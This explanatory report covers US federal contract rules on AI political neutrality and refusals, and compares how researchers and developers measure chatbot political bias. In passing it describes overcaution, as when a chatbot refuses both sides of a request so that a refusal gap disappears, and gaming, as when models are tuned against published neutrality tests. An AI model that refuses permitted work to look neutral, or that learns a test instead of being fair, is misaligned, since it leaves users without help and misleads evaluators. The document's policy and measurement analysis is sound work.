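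Some months after the launch, an employee reports that the chatbot explained a Democratic senator's bill on business loans but declined to explain a Republican's. The agency decides that this violates the neutrality principle and tells Alder to correct it. Alder can restore equal treatment by making the chatbot either explain both bills or refuse both, and Vought does not tell agencies which to prefer. Refusing both would probably be easier for Alder and worse for the public.

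Alder had to reveal which subjects its chatbot avoids only because the agency asked. It still decides which subjects those are, how cautious to make the filter, which paired prompts to test, and whether its other customers get the same settings. An agency could limit some of these choices in its contract, and a few have begun to do so.

### How agencies applied the memo

The Interior Department issued a brief procedure early, in January 2026. *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026) directs contracting officers to obtain enough information to judge compliance and to put the principles into contracts. It refers readers to Vought's appendix for the details and adds no definition of neutrality or test for it. The housing department, HUD, wrote five contract clauses of its own. One requires contractors to disclose the sources of a model's training data, and another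 requires them to support regular testing throughout the contract.

The Energy Department went further in a letter to its contracting officers on 8 May 2026, eight weeks after Vought's deadline. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a full contract clause, under which an AI system may not by default "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". A user can still ask for a particular perspective.

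The clause is stricter on developers than Trump's wording. A systematic lean breaks it even if nobody intended the lean, so a contractor can no longer blame the raw training text. The clause also has no exception for a lean the contractor has disclosed, although the letter's definitions repeat Trump's exception. Chilson's description of a light disclosure rule does not fit a contract with these terms.

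Taken literally, the clause's ban on disfavouring "any" viewpoint conflicts with its requirement for factual, grounded answers. People will certainly ask an Energy Department chatbot whether the climate is changing, and an accurate answer disfavours the view that it is not. The clause gives no rule for choosing between the two duties, but a sensible contracting officer would put accuracy first on questions of fact.

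Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. The department does not say what result counts as passing. It is also unclear who writes the questions, because the clause calls for "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". If contractors write them, the tests will have the same weakness as China's.

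The clause affects refusal policy most directly through its rule on changes. A contractor must give written notice before making a material change to its safety policies or content-moderation settings that is reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the answers. A company would often have to notify the department before loosening its filters to reduce refusals. The same would apply to rewriting a system prompt overnight to stop a scandal, if the rewrite changed the company's safety policies.

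If the department finds a material failure, the contractor gets time to correct it at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or terminate the contract. These terms do not apply to the contracts under which private organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department says this is because the policy is difficult to apply to research, and it promises further guidance.

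The Pentagon, by far the largest federal spender on AI according to the Brennan Center, issued its templates on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after the deadline. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that they cover the choice of transparency requirements, the instructions to bidders and the contract. The official who issued them called compliance mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. By then the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, had mostly removed the term "unbiased AI principles" from its own contract clause (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

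## October 2025 to late 2026: how political neutrality is measured, and what the tests find

Vought's memo lets agencies ask vendors for bias test results but does not say which tests count, and the choice of test can greatly affect the result. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of its models' replies in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. Eight months later the Washington Post put political questions to a newer OpenAI model and found that 80% of the answers contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Both figures could be right. OpenAI measured signs of bias across all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics, while the newspaper looked only at answers to contested questions and counted those with only left-leaning arguments.

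### Quizzes and forced choices

The oldest method is to give a model the kind of political quiz people take. Researchers ask it to agree or disagree with a list of statements, then convert its answers into a position on a scale. The best-known quiz, the Political Compass, has one axis for economics and another for social questions. The method requires few resources and is still common. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports on quizzes given to seven chatbots, two of them overtly political.

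In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues showed that a model's position on the compass depends partly on how the researcher asks. Models often decline to pick an option, so most researchers had added an instruction that forced them to. The answers changed with the wording of that instruction. They also changed when Röttger and colleagues paraphrased the statements or let the models reply freely.

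Asking a model the same question many times makes the result more reliable. Ceron and colleagues put each of their 239 statements to a model in 72 versions, 30 times each, and recorded a strong stance only if the 2,160 answers mostly agreed. The general direction of the scores also seems to stay the same when questions are reworded. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) notes that later work found quiz-style scores often unstable but generally further left for models trained to follow instructions. But repetition doesn't make the middle of a quiz's scale neutral, and Stray and colleagues point out that the researchers who use these quizzes don't argue that it is.

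Convovo, a research and design studio led by a Cornell professor, ran another forced-choice test during the campaign for the 2026 midterm elections. It asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so the models were not just predicting winners.

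OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A test in real accounts supports the company. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same election questions in the last days before the vote. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Convovo's result is therefore poor evidence of what most voters read, though it is good evidence of which side each model takes when a user presses it.

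### Tests that developers run themselves

OpenAI designed its October 2025 test to resemble ordinary use more closely. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one to the country "being invaded", while the neutral one is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

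An AI grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for personal political expression and asymmetric coverage, and for three other faults:

- user invalidation, such as putting the user's phrase in scare quotes;
- user escalation, where the model adopts the user's political slant and amplifies it;
- political refusals, where the model declines a political question without a justification that the Model Spec accepts.

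The older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Refusals were rare. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but were less objective on charged ones, especially charged liberal questions, where they did worst.

These scores are hard to interpret because OpenAI's own reference answers do not score zero, so the best achievable score is unknown. GPT-5 thinking was also both the grader and one of the models under test. The 0.01% estimate for ordinary use is a share of all replies, including those unrelated to politics. If 1% of replies concerned politics, it would equal 1% of the political ones. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, although a chatbot that searches can pick up a slant from the sites it finds.

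Anthropic published a different kind of test a month later and released the questions and grading instructions for anyone to use. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, in nine types of task including persuasive essays, analysis and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether each pair of replies is even-handed, whether the replies acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

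Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the first four as roughly equal. The comparison was not entirely fair to its competitors, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt that Anthropic had just updated to ask for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. Llama 4 refused 9% of Anthropic's requests, the most of any model tested, although Meta had reported a rate below 2% on debated political and social topics. The two companies made different kinds of requests, and a model that readily explains both sides of gun control may still decline to write a one-sided essay or a joke about it.

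Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. This rate is harder to interpret as a measure of quality, because a user who asked for a persuasive essay may not want the caveats that are useful in an analysis.

By September 2026 the test had become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, because the newer model was fairer when users asked for humorous political stories or asked it to persuade them of something. If the score is a share of the 1,350 pairs, only about 23 were uneven. Stray and colleagues note that AI companies have been tuning their models against neutrality tests. This is a reason to trust a near-perfect score less, because a model can learn to handle the kinds of request in a published test without becoming equally fair on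 others.

### Refusing 6% on one side and 2% on the other

Suppose a test contains 1,000 pairs, and a model refuses 60 of the requests for help with a left-wing position and 20 of the matching right-wing requests. Its average refusal rate is 4%, and the gap between the sides is 4 percentage points. Here it is beside some other hypothetical models:

| Model | Left-coded requests refused | Right-coded requests refused | Average | Gap |
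|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4 points |
| B | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| C | 3% | 1% | 2% | 2 points |
| D | 15% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| E | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The average shows how likely a political request is to be refused, and the gap shows whether that likelihood depends on which side the request comes from. A and B have the same average, but only A treats the sides differently. C's refusal rates are half of A's for both sides, but it still refuses left-coded requests three times as often as right-coded ones.

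Model D has no gap but serves both sides worse than Model A does. Model E also has no gap, because it refuses everything. A vendor could therefore comply with a rule that limited only the gap by refusing more. A rule that limited only the average would allow a small but consistent bias.

Some tests do reward refusing both sides. In Amayuelas and colleagues' adaptation of Anthropic's procedure, the grader gives the same mark for helping both sides equally and for declining both, so model E would score 100%. Anthropic guards against this by reporting refusals separately, and OpenAI does so by counting unjustified refusals as bias.

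In the same study, Amayuelas and colleagues found only 790 refusals among about 74,000 passages, or roughly 1%. But the models refused to write against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to write for one. Three of the eleven models accounted for most of this imbalance.

Gaps measured on small tests are unreliable. With only 100 pairs, model A would refuse about six left-coded requests and two right-coded ones. If each refusal fell in a different pair, an unbiased model would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

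### What readers think of the answers

An AI grader applies its developer's idea of bias, but some researchers have asked the public instead. In 2025 Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans read answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and say which party, if either, each answer favoured. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left slant in nearly all the leading models, though Democrats saw a weaker one. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

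Perceived slant has the same flaw as the gap between refusal rates, because a refusal can score as neutral while helping nobody. Balanced approval, which Stray and colleagues proposed in May 2026, avoids this by considering only replies on the Pareto frontier, where one group's approval can't rise without another's falling, and looking among them for the smallest gap in approval. Using ratios or the approval of the less satisfied group instead of the difference gave similar results.

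To test the definition, the researchers chose 20 disputes over American policy and took 200 questions from Reddit posts, many of them angry. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side, and a balanced reply with a short paragraph on each. 7,434 Americans rated the replies without knowing which model had written them. Approval scores run from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1.

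| Reply | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which no other reply beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |

Measured only by the gap, which is almost zero, Grok is the most neutral default. But liberals liked its replies less than any other default's, and conservatives liked them no better than GPT's. The gap is also small only on average across issues. Conservatives preferred Grok on deportation and taxing the wealthy, while liberals preferred it on abortion and affirmative action.

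GPT is on the frontier more often than any other default and has the largest gap. A short instruction nearly closed that gap, raising conservative approval by 0.08 and lowering liberal approval by 0.03. This is encouraging for developers because it requires no retraining. On average, readers' approval of the balanced replies was less than 10% lower than their approval of replies that took their own side.

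Approval fell much further on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these falls to readers who object to the other side appearing at all. One reader wrote that school vouchers do not have two sides. People who consider a question closed will still see bias in a model that suits most people on most issues.

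Readers can also approve of an answer that is wrong. Even a reply about a dispute over values, such as the minimum wage or policing, contains factual claims, and nobody asked the participants to check them.

### Why the results differ

The Washington Post's test of June 2026 asked whether an answer presented left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, summarises the same main finding as The Decoder: ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, and Gemini offered both sides. Here are the results by developer beside those of the two tests with comparable models:

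| Developer's model | Even-handed pairs (Anthropic) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post, from The Decoder) | Extra approval from the liberal side (Stray and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 94–95% | 43% | 0.06 |
| Gemini | 97% | 7% | 0.07 |
| GPT | 89% | 80% | 0.12 |
| Grok | 96% | 40% | 0.01 |
| Llama | 66% | not tested | 0.10 |

The versions differ, so small differences between columns mean little. The test results agree more on which model leans most than on how much it leans. Among models from the four developers that appear in all three columns, GPT does worst each time. But Claude appears nearly free of bias in the first column and one-sided almost half the time in the second.

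Those two results are compatible because the tests measure different kinds of neutrality. Anthropic asks a model for help with each side and compares the quality of the responses, which measures equal treatment. The Washington Post asked what a country should do and looked for both sides in a single answer, which is closer to measuring equal space. A model can argue either side very well when asked and still present only one side to a user who hasn't picked one.

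Some headline numbers combine neutrality with other qualities. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots' answers about elections failed Forum AI's evaluation 90% of the time. An answer failed if it fell short on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so the 90% figure is a poor measure of how many were politically slanted.

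**The grader** affects neutrality scores more than rankings. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) gave four AI models the same encyclopedia articles about politicians and the same definition of neutrality. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, and Claude 25%. All four models still rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia.

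Amayuelas and colleagues found something similar when three graders from different developers marked the same pairs. The graders' scores for even-handedness ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, but they agreed on which topics scored worst and which side the models favoured. The same model could therefore pass or fail a contract's 90% requirement depending on the grader. Using one grader to compare two models would be more reliable.

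When Anthropic checked its own grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The models' agreement could also come from a shared bias, since developers train them on similar text. They disagreed mainly over pairs in which one reply only observed that the issue was complex. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed such pairs while Claude failed them, and the difference mattered most for Llama 4. Whether an evasive answer counts as even-handed therefore depends partly on the grader.

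**The choice of topics** can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Across the eleven models that Amayuelas and colleagues tested, between 60% and 75% of pairs were even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82% on each of the other eleven topics. A vendor could therefore raise its score by including more questions on topics such as public transport. Anthropic gives every topic pair the same weight and acknowledges that an ideal test might give more weight to the issues that matter most to the public.

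**American categories** of left and right fit other countries poorly. The Washington Post counted support for single-payer healthcare as left-leaning, but public healthcare hardly divides Swedish parties. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish issues and compared the texts with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most models landed near the middle. GPT, which looks most slanted in the American tests, stood out for its neutral and balanced texts, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender.

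Even within the United States, a single left-right scale misses much of the variation in political opinion. Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty are almost unrelated to that scale. They also found that conservatives preferred most of the default replies on some issues, such as school vouchers and protection for hate speech.

**The language of the request** is another source of disagreement, and perhaps the one current tests neglect most. Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write a case for a position, a case against it and some neutral passages, on 14 topics in 16 languages. They trained software to tell the two cases apart, then measured where the neutral passages fell between them, which they call the neutral point. Because each model writes both extremes in each language, the measure needs no outside definition of left and right.

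Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, and the choice of model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer can't correct for language with a fixed adjustment. Two languages may be far apart on democracy, for example, but close or in the opposite order on another topic. Testing a federal chatbot in English therefore provides little information about its answers in Spanish.

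The effect is real but smaller than the ratio suggests, because systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was variation among passages from the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, and it came mostly from the wording of the request. The researchers also translated each phrase only once, so some of the apparent effect of language could come from their translations.

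**The user's history** can also affect a chatbot's answers, but a laboratory test that starts every conversation afresh leaves it out. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit, each participant asked the questions twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift. The results are preliminary, and two AI graders did the scoring. But a model that leaned towards each user's own party could still show no slant on average.

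### Where the lean comes from

Most American tests find some lean to the left, so the cause is probably something developers share, and training text is the obvious candidate. Ceron and colleagues used an AI classifier and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in raw training text. They found the same imbalance when they instead counted news articles from left- and right-leaning outlets in three of the text collections. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than they reported.

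Post-training appears to strengthen the lean. The stance was firmer in the example conversations than in the raw text on five of eight policy issues, including welfare and migration. This evidence comes from one family of models and, like the rest of the study's evidence, is only correlational.

Models meant to be conservative provide indirect evidence. Arya, a model from the right-wing platform Gab, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers to the Washington Post. Grok 4.3 did so in 40% of its answers, more often than it gave only right-leaning arguments. The Decoder suggests that xAI trained Grok on the same data as other chatbots, or on their output. A company that wants a conservative model apparently has to counteract most of what the model has learned.

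On transgender rights, Grok gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Elon Musk's public stance. The Decoder infers that someone intervened deliberately on this topic. Such an intervention would violate Trump's order on federal purchases more clearly than a broad lean absorbed from training text would, unless users could easily learn of the intervention.

Search results can also slant a chatbot's answers. When Convovo asked Grok for its picks in the midterms, the search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and posts from X for 41%. Bot Mutiny reports that nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia appeared too. The same model might have chosen differently with other sources, so a developer's model could pass every test when run without search, and the product that includes search could still be slanted.

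### Does accuracy conflict with balance?

Some of the lean might be a side effect of training models to be accurate. In 2024 Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, the scoring models that guide post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones. These reward models tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. The lean was strongest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

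On climate, the explanation may simply be that one side's claims are more often false. That is less plausible for labour unions, where much of the dispute is over values. The collections of true and false statements may be politically slanted, or the models may have learned to associate the style of careful factual writing with the left. Fulay and colleagues' experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, but it gives regulators who demand both truth-seeking and neutrality a reason not to assume that training for one will produce the other.

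Thilo Hagendorff argued in 2025 that when developers train models to be harmless and honest, the models must lean left, because avoiding harm, including everyone and respecting evidence are closer to progressive principles than to right-wing ones. On his view, a government cannot have a model that is both aligned and politically centred.

Hagendorff's argument depends on whose idea of harm a developer adopts. An opponent of abortion also wants to prevent harm and counts the fetus among those who can suffer it. The test results also count against the claim that a left lean is necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers to the Washington Post, and GPT's balanced replies satisfied liberals and conservatives almost equally. Hagendorff could answer that a model may present both sides while its own tendencies lean left. The forced choices in the midterms fit that reply,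 but users mostly see the answers a model presents.

Accuracy cannot explain the whole lean either. Stray and colleagues left out purely factual disputes, and four of the five default models still pleased liberals more. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty, a moral question that research can inform but not settle.

Even-handedness and accuracy can conflict on questions of fact, and some tests make the conflict worse. Anthropic's grader checks for similarly strong evidence on both sides of a pair. If the evidence for one side is much better, a model that doesn't exaggerate the weaker case has to fail the pair or weaken the stronger case. Climate change was among the worst topics for even-handedness in every model that Amayuelas and colleagues tested, but some of that unevenness may come from models reporting the science correctly.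 The Washington Post's measure has a similar problem. Only Gemini offered an argument for using the American military to conquer territory, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy, and the test counts that argument towards balance.

A better test would check the factual claims first and measure balance only in the rest, though people would still have to decide which claims count as factual. Fisher and colleagues also recommend some approximations to neutrality that apply to a whole system, or to a market with many different chatbots, and scoring individual replies cannot detect these.

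### The Dutch test of voting advice

Shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority avoided much of this argument by testing only whether four chatbots could match voters to parties. It gave the chatbots profiles of voters whose views fitted particular parties, and compared the chatbots' advice with that of established online voting guides.

The chatbots put either GroenLinks-PvdA or the PVV, Geert Wilders's party, first in 56% of cases, whatever the profile. Voters on the left tended to get GroenLinks-PvdA, and voters on the right the PVV. Parties between them rarely came first, even for voters who agreed with them. A test of left-right bias could easily have missed this fault, because the errors on the two sides offset each other. In a country with many parties, a chatbot can be balanced between left and right and still treat most parties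 unfairly.

The authority told voters not to use chatbots for this purpose and called on the companies to prevent it. In effect, it was asking for chatbots to refuse, at a time when officials in Washington were treating refusals as a sign of bias. Danish researchers reached a similar conclusion in 2026, after asking models to take positions on statements from the tests Danish voters use to compare candidates. The headline of the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) advises against using chatbots for political advice.

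Voters lose little when a chatbot refuses to give voting advice if they have a good alternative, such as the online voting guides the Dutch have had for years. They lose more if a company applies the rule too broadly. A filter that blocks party names would stop requests for advice, such as "Which party should I vote for?", but also requests for information, such as "Which parties want to build more homes?" The rule also doesn't prevent subtler influence. ChatGPT almost never told the Americans in the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit how to vote, but the emphasis of its answers still shifted slightly towards each user's own party.

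## March to October 2026: federal contract terms, from a ban on refusals to reasonable efforts

The Dutch authority wanted chatbots to refuse requests for voting advice. Less than five months later, on 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, published a draft contract clause that would forbid a large class of refusals in the AI it buys. GSA revised the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, in June and issued a final version in late September. All three versions also deal with bias, because Trump's order of July 2025 had made neutrality a condition of federal purchases.

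### One sentence in the March draft

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is mostly about data, such as who owns what officials type into a chatbot and where a contractor may store it. The ban on refusals is one sentence in the paragraph that licenses the system to the government for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the ban, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the company that supplies the model. In the next sentence, GSA adds that complying does not require retraining the model or altering its weights.

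The ban on refusals was part of the licence, not the neutrality rules, so it applied equally to every subject. But developers have good reason to refuse requests about nerve agents more readily than requests about tax policy.

GSA also left "discretionary policies" undefined, as the law firm Ward & Berry points out in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause*. Another firm's reading, in Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), is that the ban would limit filters and other guardrails "at the inference level", meaning while the model is answering, wherever they go beyond what the law requires. On that reading, a vendor could have switched off some refusals easily and others hardly at all:

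| Why a federal chatbot refuses | Could the vendor stop it without retraining? |
|---|---|
| The system prompt tells it to decline questions about politicians | Yes, by deleting the instruction |
| A separate filter blocks questions about viruses | Yes, by loosening the filter or turning it off |
| The vendor's terms of use forbid the task | Yes, by waiving the terms |
| Post-training taught the model not to write malware | Only partly, because the model may still refuse when a system prompt permits the task |
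| The law forbids the material | The ban would not apply, because the refusal is not discretionary |

The malware example shows the tension between GSA's two sentences. A developer's policy on malware is discretionary, so a refusal that follows from it seems to break the ban. But once the developer has trained the model on that policy, the policy is spread across billions of learned numbers, and no engineer can find and delete it. Ward & Berry similarly argue that safety mechanisms developers build in during training are hard to separate or disable.

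The draft can be read in two ways here. Under the first reading, the vendor breaches the contract whenever the model refuses, but does not have to retrain the model to fix this. Under the second, the vendor has to make only the changes it can make outside the model, and a refusal that comes from training is not a breach. The second reading makes more sense, because it would be odd to forbid refusals and then excuse the vendor from the only reliable way of preventing them. But it leaves open whether the vendor must write a system prompt that urges the model to comply. Such prompts can have a large effect, and xAI's experience with Grok in July 2025 is a reason to be careful with them.

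The exemption for retraining would also have encouraged vendors that wanted to keep a restriction to move it from a filter, where the ban applied, into post-training, where it probably didn't. Trained-in refusals are harder for an agency to inspect and slower to correct when they are mistaken.

Some refusals are also useful to the agency. Alder, the hypothetical company that sells a chatbot for questions about business loans, told its model to decline questions about politicians. Many agencies would want that instruction, but it is a contractor's discretionary policy, so the ban would have prohibited it. GSA did allow an agency and a vendor to agree to revise the licence paragraph, including the ban, when the agency placed an order. This option did not apply to the neutrality paragraph.

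### Neutrality and secret tests

The neutrality paragraph required a contractor to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system followed the two Unbiased AI Principles. GSA copied most of Trump's wording, including the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion that Vought had left out of the budget office's memo. But it omitted Trump's exception for judgments that the user asks for or can easily find out about, so a vendor could not defend a deliberate slant by disclosing it.

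GSA could use its own benchmarks to run automated tests on the working system at any time, and the contractor had to supply the tools to run them. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", along with anything else the government chose. GSA did not have to disclose its questions or methods and could decide whether to share the results.

The contract's safety testing could conflict with its ban on refusals. If a vendor turned off its filter for biology questions to comply with the ban, and the chatbot then gave a tester usable advice on growing a pathogen, the vendor would fail an assessment under another paragraph of the contract.

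If a system did badly, the government could suspend it until the vendor fixed the problem. If an agency ended the contract because the vendor violated the neutrality principles, the vendor would pay the reasonable cost of removing the system. The contractor was responsible for the developer's conduct as well as its own, so Alder could have lost its contract because of a political lean in a model it only licensed.

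### The June revision

GSA published its second draft on 17 June, after "substantial pushback from industry", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new version protected trade secrets, capped what a vendor could owe for removing a system, and required agencies to give vendors written notice and a chance to correct the fault before terminating for cause. GSA also narrowed the clause from AI systems in general to large language models, as shown by the clause's new title, given in Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

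The June draft was stricter on neutrality, however. GSA kept the Unbiased AI Principles but dropped the words "commercial efforts", so the contractor had to deliver a neutral system rather than just try to.

That change matters more for a language model than for most products. Because a model's replies to the same question vary, no vendor can promise that all of them will be neutral. Suppose a model gives a slanted reply to one political question in 1,000. A government test with 2,000 such questions would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). Under an absolute duty, that single reply could be a breach. A duty of effort shifts attention to whether the vendor tested for bias, how large a bias it found, and what it did next.

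It is less clear whether the June draft kept the ban on refusals, but indirect evidence suggests that GSA at least softened it. The ban had been part of the licence, and PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed "a narrower license grant" in its comments on the new draft. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, sent GSA a long list of recommended changes to the June text, none of which concerned refusals. Companies that had spent years building safety filters would probably have objected to an order to remove them. But the Alliance still asked GSA to delete the word "irrevocable" from the licence, so the draft still contained a licence, and even a narrower one could have included a version of the ban.

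### What companies and civil society groups objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. The most common complaint in Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, was that GSA had made the wrong companies responsible. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's "probabilistic AI system" does. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, said that companies in this position "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

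Nvidia argued that the clause would exclude open models from federal work. The clause could have placed duties on a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, even if that developer never dealt with the government or saw any of its data. Nvidia said such a developer could not meet those duties.

These objections are strong when applied to training. A reseller cannot change what a model learned, and a small one probably could not make a large developer do so. But GSA has a contract only with the reseller. If the reseller were responsible for nothing, an agency that found a serious bias could hold nobody accountable. The reseller can at least choose among models, test the one it picks and correct its own system prompt.

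On neutrality, the Business Software Alliance asked GSA to limit the duty to "commercially reasonable efforts", to recognise that model developers and government customers share the responsibility, and to replace its undisclosed tests with widely available evaluation methods.

The case against secret tests is good but not overwhelming. A vendor that does not know the questions cannot check its product before selling it, or tell whether a bad result comes from its model or from the grader. But a published test soon becomes less informative, because companies tune their models against it. GSA could have met much of the objection by publishing its method, its grading instructions and some sample questions, and keeping the remaining questions private.

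Civil society groups worried more about how officials might use the power to judge ideology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn sent GSA a joint letter that named the Unbiased AI Principles as a key concern. Ward & Berry gave the clearest warning about the loss of safeguards, writing that unrestricted government use could override the safety and ethical limits that developers build into their models.

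GSA acted partly for legal reasons, because Trump's order obliges agencies to buy only models that follow the principles. The March draft gave no reason for banning refusals, but the licence suggests that GSA wanted officials answerable to the law to decide how the government uses a tool it has paid for. That argument is reasonable when a chatbot refuses to summarise a controversial report. It is weaker when the refusal protects the government from its own mistakes, for example when an official asks a chatbot to run a command that would delete a database.

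### The clause that took effect in October

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add it on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, the large set of standing contracts through which agencies order commercial products.

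GSA has dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most uses of the term "unbiased AI principles". Will reported for FedScoop that a contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to respond to factual questions, to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The wording does not require balance between political sides, and accuracy is the only kind of neutrality that GSA still requires of the vendor.

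| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | None based on "discretionary policies", but no retraining | Narrower licence; fate of the ban unclear | No ban reported |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Both principles, without "commercial efforts" | "Reasonable efforts" at factual, accurate answers |
| Testing | By the government, with undisclosed benchmarks | By the government, with undisclosed benchmarks | By the government, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
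| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removal after termination | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

GSA probably dropped or changed the March ban on refusals. Will's account of the final clause covers the duties on accuracy, testing, suspension and guardrails but does not mention a ban, though a ban would have been the most striking duty. This omission suggests, but does not prove, that GSA dropped it. Wiley notes that the final clause still overrides any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, so if some version of the ban remains in the licence, a vendor could not rely on its usage policy to avoid it.

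In March, GSA wanted the system to "be truthful in responding to" factual prompts. In the final version's sentence on accuracy, GSA left out "truthful" and asked for a model that will "respond to user prompts seeking factual information". Read literally, the new wording is a mild duty not to refuse factual questions. The change may be an editing slip, but an agency could rely on it if its chatbot would not explain a senator's bill.

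Several of the objections appear to have changed the text:

- The Business Software Alliance asked for a duty of effort and got one, without the word "commercially".
- Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data", and the duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data.
- Critics of the neutrality principles saw most of them removed.

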